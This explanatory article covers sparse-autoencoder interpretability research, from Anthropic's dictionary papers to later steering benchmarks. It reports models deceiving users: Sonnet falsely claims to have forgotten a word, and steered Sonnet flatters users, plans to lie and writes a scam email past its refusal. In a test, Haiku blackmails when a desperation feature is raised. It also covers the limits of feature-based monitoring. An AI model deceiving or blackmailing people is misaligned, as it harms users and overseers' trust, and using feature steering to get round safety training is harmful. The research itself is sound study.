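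Some features in a dictionary stopped activating during training and so were wasted. At four points, the researchers reset these dead features to match activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. In the dictionary they studied most closely, 168 of the 4,096 features still never activated on 100 million tokens, and another 292 activated less than once per million tokens. The researchers left both groups out of their analysis.

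Bricken and colleagues let the encoder and decoder have different weights, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had used the same weights for both. They did this because the best direction for detecting a feature may not be the direction that the feature adds to the activations. When two features have similar directions, the encoder can distinguish them better by using a direction for each that overlaps less with the other feature. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic who reproduced the main results on another one-layer model, found that the encoder and decoder weights were only moderately similar.

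One of the learned features responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matches the feature, and the one with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Anyone examining the model neuron by neuron would almost certainly have missed the feature.

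The researchers had picked this example because it was easy to check, so they also measured how interpretable the other features were. One of them scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid the weakness in the SoLU study, he looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not even guess what a neuron represented. The difference is large, but it rests on the judgement of one person who worked on the project.

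Features also scored higher than neurons when Anthropic's model Claude did the scoring automatically. As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the language model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. The median score for these features was higher than for features from the real model. Many features from the shuffled model responded to a single token, which is easy to describe and predict. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned, which is also a reason for caution about the Pythia scores.

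A different test did distinguish the two models. Claude used a feature's description to judge which tokens the feature made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features, 58% for neurons, and no more often than chance (50%) for the shuffled model. The autoencoder gets no information about how later parts of the model use the activations, so it could not have produced this agreement between descriptions and effects just by copying patterns in the text.

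The team also replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The main dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's contribution, and the largest, trained with a lower penalty on feature activity, preserved 94.5%. These results are less impressive than they seem because, in informal experiments, a model with a much smaller layer could reach similarly high percentages. The last few percent may therefore account for a lot of what the layer does.

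Larger dictionaries tended to split features into more specific ones. With 512 entries, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 entries, there were three such features, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The team had not thought to look for the last one, a harmless "unknown unknown", and identified it only after decoding some examples. But the splitting made it less clear whether a model has a definite number of features.

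### What the October 2023 paper expected features to be good for

Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful dictionary. People should be able to tell when each feature is active and what effect it has, and together the features should account for much of what the layer does. Such a dictionary, they wrote, would allow researchers to:

- work out how much a feature contributes to the layer's output on a particular example;
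- monitor the network for a specific feature;
- change the network's behaviour in predictable ways by changing the values of features;
- show that the network has learned certain properties of the data;
- show that it is using one of those properties on a particular example;
- design inputs that activate a chosen feature and produce certain outputs.

The third item is steering, which the paper demonstrates on a small scale. The researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held one feature at a high value while the model continued the text. They found that the continuation matched their interpretation of the feature. In September, Cunningham and colleagues had also hoped their method would make models easier to steer.

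The list is mostly about understanding networks, but its item on monitoring mentions possible safety-relevant features, and Anthropic hoped that monitoring and steering models from the inside would make them safer. The list doesn't describe which features a developer should watch for, how often a monitor could be wrong and still be useful, or what steering would do better than ordinary training.

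### Older uses of the same method

Researchers had already applied sparse dictionary learning to language before 2022. Bricken and colleagues credit Faruqui and colleagues, who applied sparse coding to word vectors in 2015, and Subramanian and colleagues, who did something similar with a sparse autoencoder. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer, the type of network used for modern language models. But they looked for fewer directions than the activations had dimensions, so their dictionary was too small to undo superposition. The theory of superposition gave researchers a reason to make the dictionary much larger, and some wanted a complete one for safety reasons. Others might well have adapted the method in the same way before long, and Sharkey later estimated that the 2022 report had sped up this line of research by between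 0.1 and 4 months.

### Later versions

The basic design has lasted. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement of an encoder, a wide layer with few active units and a decoder. Several later versions correct particular faults:

- Gated autoencoders compute whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, which reduces shrinkage.
- BatchTopK autoencoders replace the charge for activity with a limit. They keep only the largest activations across a batch of inputs and set the rest to zero.
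- Matryoshka autoencoders learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that general features survive alongside specific ones.
- Transcoders predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations, which makes them better suited to studying what the layer computes.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites work on all four, and on a fault called absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken its place. For instance, a feature for words beginning with "a" might not respond to "apple" if the dictionary has a separate feature for apples. Absorption would be a problem for monitoring, because a feature could seem to have a clear meaning and still miss some of the cases it was supposed to catch. Researchers continue to find new applications anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders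 for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey of the method, cites attempts to use it to remove knowledge from models, strengthen their refusals and improve search.

In 2023 the most pressing question was whether the method would work on large models. Bricken and colleagues calculated that for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, a dictionary with 100 times as many features would need an autoencoder with about 20 billion parameters. Many features would also be so rare that the autoencoder might have to process much of the model's training text. They thought the process could cost more than the model itself, but they were optimistic because leading AI companies have a lot of experience with such engineering problems.

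## Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024: can a model's features be listed in full?

Eight months after its results on the one-layer model, Anthropic applied the same method, sparse autoencoders, to Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model at the time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported millions of features, many of them easy to describe. This was the first serious test of the 2022 plan to list a model's features and use the list to make claims about what the model will never do. The researchers found from their own measurements that the list was far from complete, and later experiments cast doubt on whether its entries are the features a model uses.

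### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team studied Sonnet's residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than a layer of neurons, so training a dictionary on it took less compute. Every earlier layer adds to the residual stream, so it can also capture a feature that the model spreads over several layers, provided none of those layers come after the midpoint.

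They trained three autoencoders of different sizes:

| Learned features | Dead | Still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

A feature counted as dead if it never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. A working feature could therefore count as dead if it represented something too rare to appear in the sample, but the team attributed dead features mostly to the training procedure, which they expected to improve.

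Nobody knew how many features Sonnet had, so the researchers based the size of the dictionary on the amount of computation available. The 34 million entries in their largest dictionary are therefore not an estimate of how many features the model has. The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of learned features times the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of computation, a bigger dictionary gets fewer steps. The researchers trained many autoencoders with different combinations of the two and recorded which combination gave the lowest loss for each amount of computation. As computation increased, the lowest loss fell roughly as a power law, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to decide how long to train the largest dictionary.

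On an average token, fewer than 300 learned features were active, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Because variance is a squared quantity, the unexplained share of up to 35% means that the missing part of a typical activation vector could be about 0.59 times as long as the vector's distance from the average. Some of this error is shrinkage, and some presumably belongs to features that the dictionary lacks. Even a claim about every feature in the dictionary therefore doesn't cover what the model does with the missing part.

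### Features for lying, flattery and insecure code

Many of the features were much more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. One responded to the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages, and to division by zero and invalid inputs, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. Another responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Few of the features closely matched a single neuron. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

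Templeton and colleagues called some features safety-relevant, meaning they were plausibly connected to ways AI systems cause harm. These included features for security holes in code, hidden backdoors, flattery, secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, biological weapons, and "biding time" while hiding one's strength. The backdoor feature also responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

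The list of features was too long to inspect, so the researchers mostly found these by writing a prompt about a concept and looking at which features were most active, with help from descriptions that a language model had written. When punctuation and other irrelevant details dominated the results, they used several prompts and kept only the features that were active on all of them and inactive on contrasting ones. Sometimes Claude wrote the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. The researchers also looked at the neighbours of interesting features, and at features with a large estimated effect on the model's answer. To find the insecure-code feature, they fitted a classifier to a small set of secure and vulnerable programs.

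One of the main attractions of dictionary learning is that training the dictionary takes no labels. But finding the insecure-code feature took labelled examples, and most of the other searches started from a concept that somebody already had in mind, which weakens this advantage. The dictionary could contain a feature for an unknown danger that nobody examines. Still, at least one useful finding was a surprise. When a user asked Sonnet to forget a word, it replied that it had, although it can't do this. The researchers looked at which features were active just before that answer and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which they might not have thought to look for.

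Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer much from the existence of such features. Knowing about lies is different from being able to lie, and both are different from actually lying. Any wide range of training text will include passages about betrayal, flatterers and killer robots. The text that most strongly activates the "biding time" feature includes film dialogue about revenge, and the text for the treacherous turns feature includes complaints about companies that bring in advertising once they dominate a market. The researchers wrote that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful.

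The researchers also asked Sonnet questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and listed the features that were active, excluding those that were also active when they asked about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts, for people who insincerely say they are fine, and for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. A model could use its concept of dangerous AI to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless, so this result is not necessarily as alarming as it sounds.

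A feature's strength is also a poor guide to its importance. Sonnet can complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The researchers switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five most important features were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, but the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th. The paper calls the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that someone who monitored only the strongest features could miss the ones that determine the answer.

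### The missing London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the list was complete by choosing families of concepts and looking for a feature for each concept. They gave the model a phrase naming the concept, took the five most active features on the phrase's last token, and had Sonnet describe what each feature responded to. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions was specifically about the concept.

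Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The dictionary therefore lacked separate features for some of the information stored in the model.

The researchers checked whether the dictionaries had features for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), and counted how often each name appeared in text like that used for training. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features still in use. For the largest dictionary, that is about one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion features in use.

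A dictionary of a billion working features would also need more data. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of features. Training computation depends on the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, so it grows with the square of the number of features. Going from 12 million working features to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much computation. This rough calculation assumes the same method and the same share of dead features, but it agrees with Templeton and colleagues, who thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. Finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computation than training Sonnet had, so they said the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

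A dictionary can represent a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. For example, it might represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. Such combinations help the dictionary reconstruct the model's activations, but a reviewer searching the list for a dangerous concept represented this way would not find it listed as one feature.

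The researchers checked whether the right concept was present when a feature was active by having Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand examples per feature. For the four features they examined closely, strong activations nearly always matched the description, but weak ones often didn't. They had more difficulty checking whether a feature activates every time its concept is present, because it's hard to collect an unbiased sample of text about a concept. A safety monitor needs to catch every instance of a concept at least as much as it needs to avoid false alarms.

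Segerie had expected an autoencoder to find no deception feature if its training text never set off the model's hidden trigger. The results from Sonnet were more encouraging, because its dictionary worked on images without having trained on any, and its security feature responded both to discussions of vulnerabilities and to vulnerable code. Templeton and colleagues hoped that a dictionary trained on abstract discussion of a danger would also detect actual instances of it. They called this evidence very preliminary, and it concerns concepts that people write about, whereas a model could also learn something that has no name in any text.

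### One San Francisco feature, then two, then eleven

Larger dictionaries contained features for new subjects, such as a group of earthquake features in the two larger ones that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Existing features also split, as base64 had in the one-layer model, so a complete list isn't just a matter of size. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven.

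The sparsity penalty encourages a dictionary to include separate entries for common combinations of features. Suppose a model represents "San Francisco" along (1, 0) and "bridge" along (0, 1), so that text about the Golden Gate Bridge gives (1, 1). A dictionary with those two entries reconstructs the vector perfectly by using each at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. If the dictionary also has an entry along (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the vector with that entry alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favours a separate entry for the combination if it is common enough, even though the model has only two features. Some models may really have a separate direction for the bridge, but researchers can't use the autoencoder's loss to distinguish the two cases.

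There may be no dictionary size that gives a complete list of features. A dictionary that is too small leaves out concepts, while a larger one may add combinations that the model doesn't treat as units. This matters for safety because a claim about "the deception feature" may apply to only one of several related features. Templeton and colleagues warned that messy feature splitting could make their results misleading, and that some findings might change if a dictionary grouped concepts about AI or dishonesty differently.

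The researchers were more worried that they had nothing to check their list of features against. They could precisely minimise a loss that combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, but they wanted an accurate account of the model, and they didn't know how reliably a low loss indicated one.

### Good scores from untrained networks

One way to check a measuring method is to apply it where there should be nothing to find. In January 2025, researchers at the University of Bristol did this with language models whose weights were random. They first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but gave a later version the more cautious title *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025).

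They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some had the random weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained autoencoders on these models and on normally trained ones, then took 100 learned features from each autoencoder. They scored automatic descriptions of these features much as Cunningham and colleagues had, but asked the scoring language model only whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones on which the feature was active.

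Among the smaller models, random networks scored lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and for the largest model the scores overlapped. The reconstruction measures were also similar in many cases. Only a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared scored at about the level of guessing, since there was nothing consistent to describe.

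The likely reason is that text has a sparse structure before any network processes it, since most words are absent from most sentences. If an input vector x is a sum of a few word directions, then x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z lists their strengths, most of which are zero. A layer of random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. The directions change but z stays the same, so an autoencoder can still find a direction for each word. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in toy models that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They did not settle which effect explains their results.

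Features from the random networks were simple, and tended to respond to only one or a few tokens in both early and late layers. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they were more abstract. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't prove an autoencoder has found something the network learned in training. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a network trained on chess than from a random one. Useful chess concepts such as a fork are not simply words in the input, so an autoencoder has less to find in a random network.

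The same reasoning suggests that some of Sonnet's features reflect what the model learned. There is no reason to expect a random network to represent "Golden Gate Bridge" along the same direction in English, Korean and Russian, or to respond to a misspelling in code but not in prose. But researchers chose these features to examine closely. For the millions of others, the evidence is mostly scores that a random network can also achieve.

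### Dictionaries that were not allowed to learn

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. Like Conjecture, they began with artificial data whose features they knew, but they made the problem harder. Conjecture's data had twice as many features as dimensions, while theirs had 32 times as many (3,200 features in 100 dimensions), with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

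When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs they tested explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, found 99.9%, so the task was possible. Explained variance did not show which designs had failed. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three found between 7% and 9%. All four found mainly the most common features, which matches the pattern of gaps in Sonnet's dictionary.

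They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 learned features on the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and compared them with three handicapped versions. One had decoder directions fixed at random values. Another could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The last had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. These are the results for BatchTopK:

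| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection test picks the one feature that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new examples. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test tries to make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Its score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts unchanged. On automatic descriptions, the version kept near its random start scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

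Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, and the detection results support this fairly well. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so finding one that detects deception in a test set is weak evidence that the model has a deception feature.

The other results are less damaging than they look. The version that came closest, the restricted dictionary, was not very random and could still learn a good deal about the model. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. Moving it until its similarity to the starting point falls to 0.8 can raise its similarity to that feature to 0.6. The editing scores also need a baseline of 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing fails completely on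 the target and succeeds completely on everything else, and the score averages the two. Truly random directions scored 0.05 above that baseline, and fully trained ones scored 0.22 above it. Across 30 comparisons covering two models, full training was significantly better in all 30 for reconstruction, 21 for detection and 20 for editing.

The researchers present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. They suggest that anyone with a new design should show that it clearly beats the random versions. That is a sensible minimum, but a dictionary could pass this test and still be a poor list of the model's features. They also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and Leask and colleagues, who found that the features are not canonical units. If two training runs produce different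 lists, at most one can be the list of the model's features.

### Enumeration in 2026

Researchers have yet to list all the features of a model like Claude 3 Sonnet, and two of the leading teams have moved towards other work. Smith writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned during 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey added that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it increasingly needed to investigate actual misbehaviour by Claude and other systems.

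Some newer tools don't need a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an autoencoder that uses English text in place of the wide layer of features. One copy of the language model turns an activation vector into a written description, another turns the description back into a vector, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The description can mention anything the model can put into words, so researchers don't have to decide how many features represent San Francisco. However, each description covers only one activation and can't support a claim about everything the model could represent.

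Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons already have one main function. If so, researchers could list a model's neurons instead of its features. Such a list is complete by construction and leaves no reconstruction error. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Mowshowitz cautions that the 1.7% figure is not directly comparable with the 90% reported for a newer model. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports Cammarata's view that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a pointed, V-shaped outline shared by cat faces and car fronts, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. If he is right, the best-known polysemantic neuron responds to the sort of shared property that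 Olah and colleagues believed they had ruled out.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard for saying a neuron has a single meaning is too loose, and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that readable neurons could guarantee a complete picture. He gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

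## Golden Gate Claude and later attempts to steer models with features

Steering needs only one feature that affects the behaviour in question, not a complete list of features. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with individual features, and steering with the Golden Gate Bridge feature became the best-known demonstration of a sparse autoencoder. In later tests, steering with features usually worked less well than simpler methods and often harmed the model's other abilities.

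### How clamping works

Templeton and colleagues steered Sonnet by clamping, which means holding one learned feature at a chosen value. For every token, a program takes the activation vector x from the middle of the model and does the following:

1. It encodes x as a list of feature strengths and decodes the list into a reconstruction x̂.
2. It records the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. It replaces one feature's strength, fᵢ, with a chosen value α.
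4. It decodes the edited list, adds e back and passes the result to the rest of the model.

Without the error term, the model would lose everything the dictionary doesn't capture, so a change in its behaviour might come from that loss instead of the feature.

Take the earlier dictionary with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and suppose x is (2, 0.3). The encoder gives strengths of 2, 0 and 0, so the reconstruction is (2, 0) and the error is (0, 0.3). Clamping the second feature to 10 gives

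2 × (1, 0) + 10 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (−3, 8.7),

and adding the error gives (−3, 9). Adding 10 times the second direction to x gives the same answer. In general,

x_new = x + (α − fᵢ) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the feature's direction. The rest of the dictionary cancels out. Clamping therefore amounts to adding a multiple of one direction, and a similar direction from any other source should steer about as well.

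Templeton and colleagues measured α in multiples of the feature's highest value on the autoencoder's training text, and mostly tried values between −10 and 10. They usually had to go beyond the range seen in that text to get interesting results. They suspected this was because related features are normally active together, while clamping changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat the same token indefinitely.

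### The bridge and the scam email

Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature for the bridge was set to ten times its maximum. In May 2024, Anthropic gave the public 24 hours to talk to a version with this feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll when users asked how to spend $10. It also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that "Golden Gate" was the first suggestion when he asked for names for a pet pelican.

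Anthropic called turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, unlike a prompt or fine-tuning. That fairly describes the change inside the model, but the effect on its behaviour was imprecise, because the model brought up the bridge even when it was irrelevant. The demonstration is better evidence that the researchers had interpreted the feature correctly than that they could control behaviour precisely. They had inferred the feature's meaning from the text and images that activate it, and turning it up made the model talk about the same subject in unrelated conversations.

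Templeton and colleagues also steered Sonnet with features they considered relevant to safety. With an insecure-code feature set to five times its maximum activation, the model wrote a program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text and never released the memory. With a flattery feature, it called a user an "unmatched genius" for claiming to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". With a secrecy feature, its written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user. Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking a stranger for money, but with a scam feature at ten times its maximum activation, it wrote one asking for $1,000,000.

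Most of these changes made the model behave worse, which helps confirm what a feature does but also provides a way around the model's safety training. In the main exception, Sonnet had falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. When the researchers clamped the internal-conflict feature to twice its maximum just before the answer, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. A feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. These were single examples, chosen because they worked, so they don't show how often steering succeeds or what else it changes.

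### Twenty-nine features and eleven kinds of bias

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested steering more systematically on the same model. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, and set each to several strengths between −20 and 20. They measured nine kinds of bias with BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. They measured political leanings with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. To see whether steering damaged the model, they also gave it general exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and questions about medical research.

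Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on the exam scores. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply for all 29 features, and extreme settings could make the model unusable.

Within the safe range, some features did roughly what their labels suggested. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Increasing the strength of a feature for gender bias awareness from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%. The feature also raised the age bias score by 13%, so turning it up to make the model fairer would have increased bias on both measures.

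The best result came from a feature for considering multiple perspectives. At a strength of 5, it lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on the BBQ questions. A feature for neutrality also lowered all nine bias scores, though it may have slightly reduced accuracy. The researchers identified these two after testing all 29 features on the same questions, so their scores probably overstate their benefit somewhat, but luck is unlikely to explain an improvement in all nine categories.

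In a small additional experiment, Anthropic found that changing the prompt shifted the political answers about as effectively as steering did, with similar side effects. Anthropic did not compare features with directions found by other methods. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) describes one such method for reducing bias. It trains a steering vector for each of eight kinds of bias on 300 examples and needs no autoencoder.

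### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison. It took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and tested two layers of each model. Each method had to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any of them, such as one that included the concept but ignored the instruction, scored zero overall.

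For each concept, the researchers generated 144 short examples, half with the concept and half without, to train the methods that needed them. They tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and scored the best one on another five. The simplest steering vector was the difference in means, which is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on those without it. Steering adds a multiple of that vector to the model's activations.

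The researchers also tested how well each method detected the concept in a passage. The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages were:

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
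| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting won easily, which is unsurprising because developers train these models to follow instructions. The loss to difference in means counts more against SAEs, because that method also adds a single direction and needs only a small set of examples. But difference in means beat the labelled SAE feature in only about 60% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and both scored far below prompting.

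The test favored SAEs in one way, because every concept came from the label of an SAE feature. But language models had written those labels, and many describe particular words instead of broader ideas. Wu and colleagues thought poor labels explained part of the result.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested that explanation on Gemma-2-9B, using posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active throughout posts with a given tag and rarely elsewhere, then kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. With these labels, features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though below prompting.

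Better labels clearly help, but the features' scores are not directly comparable with LoRA's. LoRA was scored on the original 500 concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested features on topics they had selected because a feature matched them well. These topics may be easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. The method also needs labelled text, which removes much of the convenience of an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

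### Why a good detector can be a poor control

The linear probe was among the best detectors in AxBench and one of the worst methods for steering. The two-neuron example from earlier shows how this can happen. French text has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and legal text has the direction (0, 1). Multiplying the first neuron's activation by 1.25 gives the exact strength of French and ignores legal text completely, so a good probe would use the first neuron alone. But adding (1, 0) to the activations does not simply add French, because

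(1, 0) = 1.25 × (0.8, 0.6) − 0.75 × (0, 1).

It adds French and also suppresses legal text.

A sparse autoencoder with separate encoder and decoder weights should avoid this mistake. Yet picking the feature that best detected a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving steering. Part of the reason is that a feature can respond to a concept without causing the model to mention it. Researchers usually label features by the text that activates them, but a feature's effect depends on what later layers do with it.

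Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal notes from May, gives an example. When asked for the colour of grass, the model activates two features that both respond to "green" and make green-related words more likely in the output. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that connects features in different layers. Suppressing the first feature changes the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second has no effect. The researchers found that the first feeds into later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second feeds into features for the codes that represent colours on web pages. When they asked for the code for green and suppressed the second feature, the model gave the code for blue.

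They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing scores 0.5. Given only the text that most activated each feature, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding information about the later features improved this to 0.381, and adding the output words each feature favoured improved it to 0.355. The gain is modest and the sample is small, but the first score matters more for safety because it suggests that the usual way of labelling features reveals little about which of several similar features will steer the model.

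The same problem occurred with desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5. In a blackmail scenario like the one Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6, Haiku also normally refuses to blackmail. Strengthening one desperation feature made it do so, but strengthening the other candidates did not. Only the effective feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it.

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, offers two further conjectures about why steering can fail. A model may build up a feature over several layers, so that an autoencoder at one layer captures only part of it and later layers still add the rest. Later layers may also restore a feature that someone has suppressed. Goodfire found that turning on one feature was often enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing a behaviour frequently required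 suppressing several similar features. Steering may therefore be least reliable for removing a dangerous tendency, one of the uses developers would most want it for. Goodfire had offered the public a chat interface for steering Llama 3 with SAE features, which it deprecated in February 2026.

### Making a model refuse more

Strengthening refusal is the most direct safety use of steering that researchers have measured. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested it on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Steering made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more safe ones, and lowered its scores on benchmarks of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a benchmark question, so steering must have lowered its scores in some other way.

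Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared this with a simpler method in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* They calculated a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmful requests it answered from its average on harmful requests it refused. They then either added this direction to the activations or strengthened the SAE features most similar to it. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B complied with 91% of the harmful requests in the test and solved 70% of a set of school maths problems.

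For this model, adding the refusal direction was a better way to increase refusals than strengthening the SAE features. Adding the direction reduced compliance with harmful requests to 18% and left the maths score at 68%. Strengthening the SAE features until compliance fell to 17% reduced the maths score to 51%. At the strongest SAE setting, the model complied with almost no harmful requests but solved only 4% of the maths problems.

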